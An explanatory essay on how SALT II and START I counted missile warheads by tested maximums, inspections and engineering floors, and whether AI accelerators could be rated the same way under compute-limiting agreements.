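# Rating weapons by their maximum tested capability, and whether AI chips could be rated the same way

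## Background: hidden warheads and chips that run at many speeds

In arms control, a tested-maximum rule limits or counts every weapon of a type by the largest load its owner has tested on that type. The rule is useful when one state can watch another's tests but cannot look inside its deployed weapons. SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear arms signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1979, limited each existing type of land-based missile to the largest number of warheads with which that type had flown. Accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, present a similar difficulty because one chip can run at several speeds, and an outsider cannot tell from the number of chips which speed their owner uses.

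### Missiles, launchers and warheads

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes of flight. Its payload then coasts along a high arc, mostly above the atmosphere, and falls toward the target. SALT II dealt with three kinds of ballistic missile: intercontinental (ICBMs), submarine-launched (SLBMs), and air-launched. ICBMs are land-based and have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. A launcher holds and fires the missile, and can be an underground silo or a tube in a submarine, for example. A reentry vehicle is a heat-resistant shell that carries one warhead back through the atmosphere.

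The first long-range missiles carried a single reentry vehicle. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles carrying several, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. Each was aimed at its own target, so one silo could threaten several places at once. The treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* defines the mechanism. After the reentry vehicles separate from the booster, a dispensing mechanism with its own computer and small engines, or equivalent devices on the vehicles themselves, sends them along unrelated paths to separate aim points.

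Satellites can easily find a missile silo because it is large and fixed, has a heavy lid, roads and fences, and takes long enough to build that they can photograph the construction many times. The warheads sit at the top of the missile inside, usually under a protective nose cone. A photograph of the silo with its lid closed doesn't show them, and one with the lid open would show little more than the cone.

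Knowing which type of missile is in a silo does little to show how many warheads it carries. The treaty's list of MIRVed missiles names four Soviet types, and all four had flown both with a single reentry vehicle and with several independently targetable ones. Two identical silos could therefore hold the same type of missile with different numbers of warheads. Flight tests are much easier to observe, because radar can track each reentry vehicle as it separates and falls.

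### SALT II in outline

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the treaty never took legal effect. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022), the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan kept the US Senate from ratifying it, and the Soviet Union did not ratify it either. The Center says both states nonetheless honoured the terms until 1986, a year after the treaty was due to expire.

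It is probably safer to say that the treaty was largely observed. When Ronald Reagan abandoned it in 1986, he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of ICBM when the treaty allowed only one, exceeding the limit on delivery vehicles, and encrypting the data that missiles transmitted during test flights. These charges may not all have been fair, but the one about encryption matters for any rule that relies on tests, because those data help the other side work out what a missile can do.

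The treaty's overall ceilings fit inside one another:

| Ceiling | What counted toward it |
|---|---|
| 2,400 at entry into force, 2,250 from 1 January 1981 | ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers, and air-launched ballistic missiles with a range above 600 km |
| 1,320 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and SLBMs, MIRVed air-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 km |
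| 1,200 | The same, without the bombers |
| 820 | Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs only |

None of these figures counts warheads, and the same launchers could carry very different numbers of them. If each of the 820 ICBM launchers held a missile with three reentry vehicles, the total would be 2,460 warheads. With ten each, the most either side had tested on an ICBM, it would be 8,200. A separate limit for each missile type had to restrict the number of warheads.

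SALT II did not provide for inspectors on the other side's territory. Each state relied on its own "national technical means", which included satellites, radar and the interception of test signals. Both agreed not to interfere with the other's observation or impede it through deliberate concealment. The negotiators therefore had to count things that a state could determine from a distance, which ruled out the number of warheads on a missile in its silo.

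### What an accelerator does, and why it has several speeds

An AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers. To run the model, a computer multiplies incoming numbers by the stored ones and adds up the products. A large language model requires billions of these operations for each word of an answer. To train a model, the computer does the same arithmetic on a large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the stored numbers. An accelerator is a chip with many small units that multiply and add in parallel. Its throughput is the number of arithmetic operations it completes per second.

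A throughput figure means little without the number format, which is how the chip encodes each number in a fixed quantity of bits (binary digits). Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Shorter formats are less precise but take less work to compute with, just as shorter numbers are easier to multiply by hand. Working out 3.847 × 2.163 takes sixteen single-digit products and gives about 8.321. Rounding first, to 3.8 × 2.2, takes four products and gives 8.36, an error of roughly half a percent.

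Many AI calculations tolerate such errors, so designers build accelerators that process shorter numbers faster. As a rough rule, halving the bit length doubles the throughput, but there are exceptions, and not every chip supports every format.

A chip can also run faster by skipping multiplications by zero, since the result is always zero, if its software has marked in advance where the zeros are. This is called sparse arithmetic, while dense arithmetic carries out every multiplication. On some accelerators, the skipping works only if the developer has forced zeros into a fixed pattern, such as two in every group of four numbers. The maker can then advertise twice the dense rate, even though the chip skips half of the operations counted in that figure.

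A hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers might perform 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Its maker might also claim 8,000 trillion for sparse 4-bit work. All four figures describe the same chip, and the highest is eight times the lowest.

These figures are also all theoretical peaks, the rates the chip would reach if every arithmetic unit worked on every clock cycle. Real programs fall short because units wait for data from memory or other chips. A chip type's demonstrated throughput is the highest rate that anyone has shown one of its chips to reach in an actual run.

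A large data centre resembles a missile field in that outsiders can see the site but not how the equipment is set. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might verify and enforce an agreement on AI hardware, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, and warn that detection might fail below that size. Cooling equipment makes these buildings recognisable, but it does not reveal whether the chips inside are multiplying 16-bit or 4-bit numbers. A chip's setting is harder to verify than a missile's load because a chip can change number format between one program and the next, while a crew has to open a missile to change what it carries.

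### Why a ceiling on computing power needs a rating

Schemes for limiting AI through its hardware usually start from a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a state or company could break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that drafters can express this threshold as total operations, operations per second, or another measure such as Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's theoretical peak speed by the bit length of the operation. Drafters must also specify which types of chip the agreement covers.

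Counting chips would be simpler, but it would treat a slow chip the same as a fast one, and states use different hardware. According to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could obtain under licence, and that China was trying to build its own range. Even the "H100-equivalent", the unit Koopmanschap and Barten use for the size of a facility, depends on a conversion rate between chip types.

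The number format used to count chips can decide which state has more computing power. Suppose one state owns 100,000 of the invented chips described above. A second state owns 200,000 of a plainer type, which performs 600 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,200 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and has no 4-bit units. The second state has 20 percent more throughput than the first when chips are counted at 16 bits, but the first has two-thirds more than the second when each chip is counted at its fastest dense format. Both counts are correct, so a ceiling that applies to both states needs one agreed rating for each chip type, and every chip of that type must count at that rating.

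Published proposals address part of this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories such as production caps, chip registries, inspections and kill-switches. Two of the eight proposals restrict a chip's rate of operations and its numerical precision. None of the categories is a rule that rates a chip type by the best performance anyone has demonstrated on it, and no treaty or published proposal is known to contain one. Applying the missile rule to chips is therefore an argument by analogy.

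### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known international agreement limits how many accelerators a state may own or how fast they may run. The effective controls are national, above all US export restrictions. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department issued new rules on 16 November on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected.

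The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A ceiling that counted only the chips on a state's own soil would miss that share.

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' official accounts side by side. The accounts match closely, except that the White House now writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". In both accounts, the governments promised a further exchange in or by November.

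On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to swap methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not list hardware limits among the aims of the dialogue. Public reports do not show whether the promised exchange took place as a separate session.

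Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The agreement is legally weak. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

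On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear risk, and it does not mention AI or chips. Even on nuclear weapons, the three leaders promised only a dialogue, with no timetable and no plan for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

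Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Nothing public suggests that they plan to discuss a ceiling on chips there, though the talks on testing and incidents could give the two governments some practice in exchanging technical information.

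A rating rule for accelerators is therefore something to design, not something states are negotiating now, and the missile precedent raises two questions about it. Should every chip of a type be counted at the highest throughput anyone has demonstrated on that type? And once a better test result uses up more of a state's own allowance, which tests will states and chip makers still run, and which results will they publish?

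## What SALT II said about tested warhead numbers

SALT II is often summarized as counting every missile at the largest number of warheads its type had carried in a test. According to Lowenthal's *The START Proposal* (1982), a Congressional Research Service study, American negotiators argued that because nobody could see a missile's load in its silo, each side had to presume that the missile carried the most reentry vehicles its type had carried in an observed test.

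The two states used the test record to decide which launchers counted toward SALT II's ceilings for MIRVed missiles, and how many reentry vehicles a missile could carry. They did not use it to add up warheads, because SALT II had no ceiling on total warheads. START I, signed in 1991, counted a fixed number of warheads for each deployed missile toward a national total.

### Which launchers counted as MIRVed

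Under Article II.5, the MIRV ceilings covered launchers of any type that their owner had developed and tested for launching MIRVed missiles. Carter and Brezhnev also signed a set of agreed statements and common understandings, published by the American Presidency Project. Under these, if one launcher had been tested for launching MIRVed missiles, every launcher of its type counted, except those used only for testing and training. Any launcher that contained a MIRVed missile also counted. A missile was MIRVed if its type had flown with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if that type had also flown with one.

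Americans called this rule "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". According to Lowenthal, the United States had urged it for years before the Soviet Union accepted it. It mattered most for three Soviet ICBMs that had flown with both single and multiple reentry vehicles. By Lowenthal's figures for one of them, the SS-18, 58 missiles carried a single reentry vehicle, 225 carried eight, and 25 carried ten. All 308 silos counted equally toward the ceiling of 820 for launchers of MIRVed ICBMs, including the 58 whose missiles carried one warhead.

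On the day of signing, the United States declared 550 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs and 496 for MIRVed SLBMs. The Soviet Union declared 608 and 144. Each country's total was below the combined ceiling of 1,200, and neither had to reveal how many warheads those missiles carried. A launcher stayed in the count until its owner dismantled or converted it under agreed procedures, even if the owner had removed reentry vehicles from the missile inside.

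SALT II did assign a load to heavy bombers. If a type of bomber was equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, every bomber of that type counted as carrying the largest number that any one of them was equipped to carry. The average across all these bombers could not exceed 28, and the two states agreed not to equip their existing types for more than 20. This rule is closer to the common summary, but the number was based on the bomber's equipment, not flight tests.

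The rule for a cruise missile's range used both tests and design. If one missile had flown more than 600 kilometres, every missile of its type counted as long-range. The negotiators also defined range as the distance a missile could cover in its standard design mode before its fuel ran out, so a state could not keep a long-range type out of the count by testing it only on short flights. An accelerator's theoretical peak is a similar design figure. By contrast, the negotiators used only flight tests to determine the number of reentry vehicles on a ballistic missile.

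### How many reentry vehicles a missile could carry

Article IV.10 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more reentry vehicles than that type had carried in any test as of 1 May 1979, seven weeks before the signing. The rule froze each type's limit at that date. If the Soviet Union had later flown a type with two reentry vehicles above its limit, the flight would have violated the treaty and left the limit unchanged.

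The limit for submarine missiles was looser. Article IV.12 allowed any SLBM to carry up to 14 reentry vehicles, the most that either state had flown on an SLBM by the same date. A type that had flown with only seven could go to 14. Neither state had any air-launched ballistic missiles, so the negotiators applied the ICBM limit of ten to them. A separate protocol banned testing or deploying them until the end of 1981.

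The two states also recorded the maximum tested number for each of the seven MIRVed types they had at the time:

| Missile type | Owner | Launched from | Maximum tested number | Most the treaty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Silo | 7 | 7, reduced to 3 by a separate promise |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarine | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarine | 7 | 14 |
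| RS-16 (US name SS-17) | Soviet Union | Silo | 4 | 4 |
| RS-18 (SS-19) | Soviet Union | Silo | 6 | 6 |
| RS-20 (SS-18) | Soviet Union | Silo | 10 | 10 |
| RSM-50 (SS-N-18) | Soviet Union | Submarine | 7 | 14 |

Of the seven tested numbers, only the four for silo-based missiles served as limits. The three for submarine missiles were a record of what had been flight-tested, but an agreed record was still useful. Without one, each side would have had only its own observations of the other's tests, and any difference between the two accounts could have become a dispute about compliance.

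Each state could also develop one new type of light ICBM, which had no test record on 1 May 1979. The treaty limited this type to ten reentry vehicles, the most that any ICBM had carried, and set a second limit based on the type's own tests. After the type's 25th flight, or its last flight before deployment began if that came sooner, the state could never test or deploy it with more reentry vehicles than it had already carried. For example, a missile that had flown with at most eight by its 25th launch would have been limited to eight.

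The owner had to report the dates of the first launch and the launch that ended this period. The number could still rise until the period ended, so a state that might someday want ten reentry vehicles had good reason to test ten early on, even if it expected to deploy fewer.

These rules also needed a definition of a new type, or a state could have built a larger missile and presented it as an old one. An ICBM counted as new if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant, or if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from the missiles already tested. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, their dispensing mechanism, and any decoys or other aids for penetrating missile defences. The negotiators made an exception for a missile that was lighter only because it carried less than the type's maximum load, so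 an owner could remove reentry vehicles without creating a new type.

### Preventing ways around the limits

A state could have tried to learn how a missile would perform with more reentry vehicles without flying it with that many. The dispensing mechanism, often called a bus, releases reentry vehicles one at a time and changes course before each release. A bus carrying six reentry vehicles can make these maneuvers ten times. An observer would see only six reentry vehicles released, but the owner's engineers would have learned most of what they needed to know to deploy ten.

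For tests after 1 May 1979, the two states therefore agreed to limit release manoeuvres, whether or not the missile released anything. A Soviet RS-18, which had a limit of six, could release four reentry vehicles and rehearse two more releases, but not three. Decoy releases did not count if the missile used a visibly different procedure for them.

Another agreed statement prevented states from making reentry vehicles lighter. Suppose a missile can lift 2,000 kilograms of reentry vehicles and has flown with four that weigh 500 kilograms each. If its owner develops one that weighs 250 kilograms, the missile can lift eight. The limit of four would still apply, but the owner could test the lighter version four at a time and be ready to load eight on leaving the treaty. Loading the extra vehicles would be break-out, the quick use of capability that a state has held in reserve.

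Neither state could test or deploy an existing type of multiple-warhead ICBM with a reentry vehicle lighter than the lightest one that type had already flown with. If an ICBM carried a single reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the missile's throw-weight, which left little spare capacity for more. Both restrictions applied only to ICBMs.

Outside observers checked these limits partly through telemetry, the signals a missile sends during a test. Encryption of these signals was already causing friction in the 1970s. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a report by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the talks, repeats a charge that the Soviet Union had encrypted signals from tests of the SS-20, a shorter-range mobile missile. According to the report, American analysts later decoded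 the signals and believed the missile had flown with about 900 kilograms of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, it could have reached intercontinental range.

The State Department cleared the Soviet Union of illegally withholding test data under the earlier SALT agreement. The ballast claim is secondhand, and the Heritage Foundation was arguing that the Soviet Union had not complied. But the claim illustrates why radar alone isn't enough, because a missile can fly well below its full capability and the difference may show up only in its signals.

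SALT II let each state transmit its test data however it liked, including in encrypted form, but prohibited "deliberate denial of telemetric information" when this impeded verification of the treaty. The rule was hard to apply because the two sides could easily disagree about which data the observer needed. A state that complained also had to reveal something about which signals it could not read. Complaints went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body for discussing compliance. Lowenthal stresses that it was not a court and that raising an issue there did not guarantee a result.

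Encryption probably threatened some limits more than others. Lowenthal explains that the United States could use radar and other means to observe the release of reentry vehicles, even on flights that stayed inside Soviet territory. But estimating throw-weight depended largely on intercepted signals and complex calculations. Rehearsed releases were probably also harder to check than real ones, because they gave radar no extra object to count.

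The ban on deliberate concealment explicitly covered testing, including attempts to hide which missiles went with which launchers. The parties also agreed not to use shelters over ICBM silos that impeded verification. A dispute over such a cover had arisen in early 1977, when the United States saw a large net over a Soviet test silo. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviet Union denied that the earlier agreement applied but removed the net.

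Under a special rule in SALT II, every ICBM launcher at two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, counted toward the MIRV ceilings. The negotiators did not record a reason, but the rule makes sense if American observers could not reliably tell which launchers held MIRVed missiles. Counting them all removed the need to tell them apart, but it meant that any launchers there without MIRVed missiles also used up part of the Soviet limit.

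The two states agreed that new or substantially altered launchers for MIRVed missiles would have to look different from launchers for other missiles, except where construction was already under way when they signed.

### Why a test record can substitute for inspection

The case for relying on flight tests can be broken down into four premises:

1. An outsider cannot see how many reentry vehicles a deployed missile carries.
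2. Missiles of one type are interchangeable, so any of them could carry a load that one of them has flown with.
3. A military will not rely on a load that it has never flown.
4. An outsider can watch the flights and count the reentry vehicles.

If all four are true, the maximum tested number is an upper limit on how many warheads any missile of the type carries, and the other side can work it out from a distance. The actual load may be much smaller.

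The easiest premise to defend is that a missile's load is hidden. Lowenthal writes that physical inspection was the only sure way to count the warheads on a missile in its launcher, and that inspectors would have to check widely and repeatedly to remove doubts. He thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse this, and that the United States might too. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Trident II Missile Test Program* (1987) adds that even a highly intrusive inspection would give confidence in the count only during the inspection and immediately afterward.

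SALT II treated SS-18s with one reentry vehicle and those with ten as the same type, but converting one into the other might take time, since the missile might need a different dispensing mechanism. Treating them all alike therefore overstates what the owner could fire immediately. It more accurately measures what the owner could have after refitting, which is what matters if the concern is break-out.

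The argument depends most on the claim that militaries won't rely on untested loads, which is also its most doubtful claim. There is good evidence for a weaker version. The Congressional Budget Office explains that engineers prefer to flight-test a missile as it will be deployed, because a flight test is the most realistic way to learn how it would perform in war. According to Lowenthal, Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that a weapon system needed 20 to 30 tests before anyone could consider it reliable.

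A preference for testing does not guarantee that states will test every missile with the full load they deploy. The Congressional Budget Office calls flight tests an inadequate basis for counting, because states might deploy some missiles with more warheads than they had carried in tests. The ban on rehearsed releases also suggests that engineers could learn something useful without flying the full load, since negotiators probably would not have needed the ban otherwise. An observer enforcing the limits could check directly whether a state had tested too many reentry vehicles, but could only infer from the tests that it had not deployed too many.

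The rule could also overcount warheads. Brown's figure of 20 or 30 flights was for a whole weapon system, whereas the treaty counted a given load after one flight. A state might try a heavy load once, dislike the result and never deploy it, but the maximum tested number would still include it.

An outsider's ability to observe the flights depends partly on how many there are. Brown claimed only that the United States could monitor enough Soviet tests to build a reliable record, not that it could monitor every one. That may be sufficient if a state needs many flights. Suppose an observer has an even chance of catching each test, independent of the others. The probability of missing all 20 flights with a new load is then one in 2<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. If the state is satisfied after a single flight, the probability of missing it is one in two. Good monitoring therefore depends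 on the military being reluctant to trust a load it has barely tested.

### Minuteman III and Trident C-4

Two American missiles show how the tested number could miss the real load in either direction.

The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. In a common understanding attached to Article IV.10, it declared that it had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three during the term of the treaty, and would not do so. The 550 missiles would carry 1,650 warheads at three each or 3,850 at seven each, so a difference of 2,200 warheads depended on that commitment.

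The Soviet Union could check part of this promise by watching whether later Minuteman III flights carried more than three reentry vehicles. It could not check how many the missiles in silos carried, and the United States still had the knowledge it had gained from the flights with seven. By the logic of the tested-maximum rule, the Soviet Union should have presumed seven. Three may have been easier to accept because SALT II didn't count warheads, so the choice did not affect either side's position under the launcher ceilings.

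The choice between counting three or seven warheads per missile would have mattered a great deal under a treaty that limited warheads. In May 1982, Ronald Reagan proposed a limit of 2,500 warheads on each side's land-based missiles. The 550 Minuteman IIIs would have fitted within that limit if counted at three warheads each, but would have exceeded it by more than half if counted at seven. Lowenthal thought either side would find it very hard to accept a promise like the American one once the totals came down, because a smaller number of hidden warheads could then upset the balance.

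Poseidon had a similar gap, and there was no promise to narrow it. The missile had been flight-tested with 14 reentry vehicles but reportedly carried nine or ten on average. By Lowenthal's count, the 320 Poseidon missiles then deployed carried between 2,880 and 3,200 warheads, compared with 4,480 if each had carried the tested maximum.

Trident C-4 is the opposite case. The agreed record lists it at seven warheads, but the United States designed it for eight, and Lowenthal describes it as carrying eight. A submarine with 24 of these missiles had 192 warheads, 24 more than the agreed record would imply. SALT II allowed this because its limit for submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs) was 14 warheads each. If the negotiators had frozen each SLBM type at its own tested number, as they did for ICBMs, the United States would have had to carry one fewer warhead on every Trident C-4.

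The figure was probably seven because the agreed record listed only reentry vehicles that had flown. The limit on release manoeuvres applied to tests after 1 May 1979, so an earlier test could have simulated an eighth release without changing the missile's number. That date fell between Trident C-4's first flight in 1977 and its entry into service in October 1979. Test missiles also don't always carry a full set of reentry vehicles. The Congressional Budget Office notes that on one early flight of the later Trident II, an electronics pod took the place of a reentry vehicle.

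The same gap in the rules may have benefited the Soviet Union much more. The agreed number for the SS-18 was ten, but Lowenthal and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* both report that the missile had been tested for the release of 14 warheads. Lowenthal gives no date for the tests. Any held before 1 May 1979 would have left the limit at ten, while later ones would have broken the treaty's terms. Across the 308 SS-18s, counting 14 warheads per missile instead of ten adds 1,232 warheads.

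## Other ways to set a number for each missile type

START I, signed in 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads each. To apply the limit, the two sides needed a way to count the warheads on each missile. They could assign each missile type a single number, based on flight tests, inspections, engineering estimates or bargaining, or they could count what each missile carried.

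The choice of method makes a large difference to the warhead count. Suppose a state has deployed 100 missiles of one type. Engineers estimate that the missile could lift twelve reentry vehicles, and the state has flown it with as many as ten. Half of the missiles carry eight and half carry four, and inspectors who open a few find eight at most. The force counts as 1,200 warheads on the engineering estimate, 1,000 on the test record, 800 on the inspection result and 600 on the actual loads. Negotiators could also agree on another number for reasons that have little to do with the missile.

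### Three aims that conflict

The Congressional Budget Office judged counting rules by how well they accurately represent the number of warheads deployed, discourage a state from secretly adding more, and reduce the potential for break-out. In the example, 600 is the accurate total, but a state counted at 600 could load ten warheads on every missile and have 1,000. Counting 1,200 allows for that possibility, but it is twice the number of warheads the state has deployed.

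Engineers can estimate a missile's capacity from its size, its fuel, or the size and weight of the bus that releases the reentry vehicles. If the count assumes a full missile, the owner gains nothing by secretly filling it. But the estimate is too high for any missile that its owner has deliberately left partly empty.

The treaty can count every missile of a type at the largest number of reentry vehicles that inspectors find on any one of them. Repeated inspections make secret additions risky. They do little to prevent break-out, because inspectors see only the current load, and a crew could install more reentry vehicles next month.

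Counting the warheads each missile actually carries also relies on inspectors, but gives each missile its own number. The Congressional Budget Office saw three problems with doing this for Trident II, an American submarine missile with an eight-warhead and a twelve-warhead version. The Soviet Union would have had trouble finding out how many of each version the United States had deployed. The United States could have converted eight-warhead missiles to carry twelve. The precedent would also have required the United States to count some Soviet SS-18s as carrying one warhead, even though others carried ten or more.

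A negotiated number is only as accurate as the two sides want it to be. In 1987 the negotiators were considering an agreed number of warheads for each missile type, together with what the Congressional Budget Office called collateral constraints. These supporting restrictions make it harder to add warheads in secret and slower to add them after leaving the treaty.

The Congressional Budget Office did not score every rule against every aim, but its remarks and some inference from them give this comparison:

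| Source of the number | Accuracy | Resistance to secret additions | Resistance to break-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Fair, with errors in both directions | Weak without inspections, since a state may load more than it has flown | Partial: covers loads the owner has practised, but not unused lifting capacity |
| Inspections, one number per type | Good if all missiles of the type carry the same load | Strong while inspections continue | Weak |
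| Engineering estimate | Poor, usually too high | Strong | Strong |
| Negotiation | Depends on the bargain | Depends on the supporting restrictions | Depends on the supporting restrictions |
| Actual load of each missile | Best | Depends on frequent inspections | Weak |

The Congressional Budget Office concluded that no single rule seemed to achieve all three aims. That finding counts equally against using the tested maximum alone and using any of the other rules alone.

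### The numbers agreed in December 1987

The two governments argued over these rules at the Washington summit of December 1987. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting on 9 December between Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff. Under the Soviet draft, flight tests would determine the warhead numbers of existing missiles. The Americans wanted to list a number for each type in the treaty and let inspectors check it.

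The United States had therefore moved away from the presumption it had pressed on the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The memorandum doesn't explain the change. A plausible reason is that a test-based rule would have overstated the American total under a ceiling on warheads, because Minuteman III and Poseidon had been tested with more warheads than they carried when deployed.

Admiral John Howe described how an inspection might work. A Soviet inspector would choose an American submarine and one of its launch tubes, such as number 8. The Americans would remove the missile and take it to a facility, where the inspector could confirm that it carried no more than the permitted number. Inspectors could check land-based missiles the same way.

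Akhromeyev called this excellent but objected that the United States could still break out by adding warheads. If it had tested the MX missile with 10, 12 or even 14 warheads and declared it at 10, there would be no problem under strict inspections while relations were good, but it could add the extra warheads if tensions rose. His objection matches the Congressional Budget Office's criticism of inspections. It is probably the best argument for keeping test records in the count, because they show what an owner has learned to do, and removing warheads does not erase that knowledge.

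At the same meeting, the two sides disagreed about heavy bombers. The Soviet Union wanted flight tests to determine how many long-range cruise missiles each type of bomber would count as carrying. Ambassador Ron Lehman replied that a bomber's load varied with its fuel, equipment and mission, so it would be impossible to establish what it carried on a particular day. The Americans offered to count each bomber as carrying six cruise missiles and never to load more than 20 on one. An AI accelerator is more like a bomber than a missile, because its owner can change what it does from one job to the next.

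START I eventually counted each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for these missiles as ten warheads, though each could carry up to 20. It counted each of the first 180 Soviet ones as eight, though each could carry up to 16. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, this discount allowed 1,500 American warheads and 1,440 Soviet ones to go uncounted. The negotiators knowingly gave up accuracy. The United States had long favoured lenient treatment for bombers, which are slower than missiles and can be recalled.

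For missiles, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev adopted the American approach on 10 December. Their joint statement, published by the Reagan Library (1987), gave the number of warheads that both sides assumed each existing type was deployed with. It listed seven types with one warhead each: the American Minuteman II and the Soviet SS-11, SS-13, SS-25, SS-N-6, SS-N-8 and SS-N-17. The other twelve appear below. The tested numbers come from the agreed SALT II record, except for Trident II. According to the Congressional Budget Office, that missile's sixth test flight carried nine reentry vehicles.

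| Missile type | Owner | Number agreed in 1987 | Maximum tested number on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 3 | 7 |
| Peacekeeper (MX) | United States | 10 | None agreed |
| Poseidon | United States | 10 | 14 |
| Trident I (C-4) | United States | 8 | 7 |
| Trident II | United States | 8 | At least 9 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | 10 | 10 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | 6 | 6 |
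| SS-24 | Soviet Union | 10 | None agreed |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | 7 | 7 |
| SS-N-20 | Soviet Union | 10 | None agreed |
| SS-N-23 | Soviet Union | 4 | None agreed |

Three American missile types, Minuteman III, Poseidon and Trident II, were assigned fewer warheads than they had been tested with. Some Soviet SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles but were counted as having one warhead each, because the three could not be aimed at separate targets. The SS-N-23 may also have been assigned fewer warheads than it was tested with, but the joint statement gives only the agreed number, four, and not the number used in tests.

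The list was therefore mostly a record of deployed loads. It raised the number for Trident I to the eight warheads the United States had designed it to carry, and it let the United States count Minuteman III at three without the separate promise it had relied on in SALT II. The list alone did not address Akhromeyev's worry. The leaders said that their negotiators would develop ways to verify the numbers, and they put off deciding how to count future missile types.

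### How START I combined the rules

The signed treaty used both approaches. Under Article III.4, reproduced in the State Department's *START Treaty*, missiles of existing types counted at the numbers listed in an attached memorandum, which were the 1987 numbers with one change, for the SS-N-18. A new type would count at the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test, the rule the Soviet Union had wanted for existing missiles.

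This system used "warhead" as a unit of account and "reentry vehicle" for the physical object. A missile with four reentry vehicles could count as eight warheads toward its owner's limit of 6,000.

START I, like SALT II, counted rehearsed releases along with real ones. Under START I, however, the total set the number for a new type of missile, so a rehearsed release could raise the number assigned to every missile of that type.

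Once a type had its number, the owner could never raise it, and could not test or deploy the missile with more reentry vehicles than that. No missile could carry more than ten. A state developing a new missile therefore had to decide early how many reentry vehicles to test it with. Testing with many would make each deployed missile use up more of the national ceiling, while testing with few would limit the type for as long as the treaty lasted.

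A state planning for break-out might accept that limit. It could build a powerful missile, test it with only two or three reentry vehicles, and deploy it at that low count under the ceiling, knowing that it had room for many more. The negotiators added a minimum count based on engineering to deal with this.

### The 40 percent floor

The minimum depended on two measurements. One was the missile's throw-weight, the payload it can lift. The other was the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle flown on that type. The negotiators took 40 percent of the throw-weight, divided it by the weight of that reentry vehicle, and rounded down:

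minimum number = (0.40 × throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest tested reentry vehicle), rounded down

The missile counted at this minimum or at its maximum tested number, whichever was larger.

If a new missile has a throw-weight of 4,100 kilograms and its lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 200 kilograms, 40 percent of the throw-weight is 1,640 kilograms, and dividing that by 200 gives 8.2. The missile therefore counts as at least eight warheads, even if its owner has flown it with only five. If its owner has flown it with ten, it counts as ten. This missile would have been among the largest new types that either side could build, since START I banned new types of ICBM with a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms.

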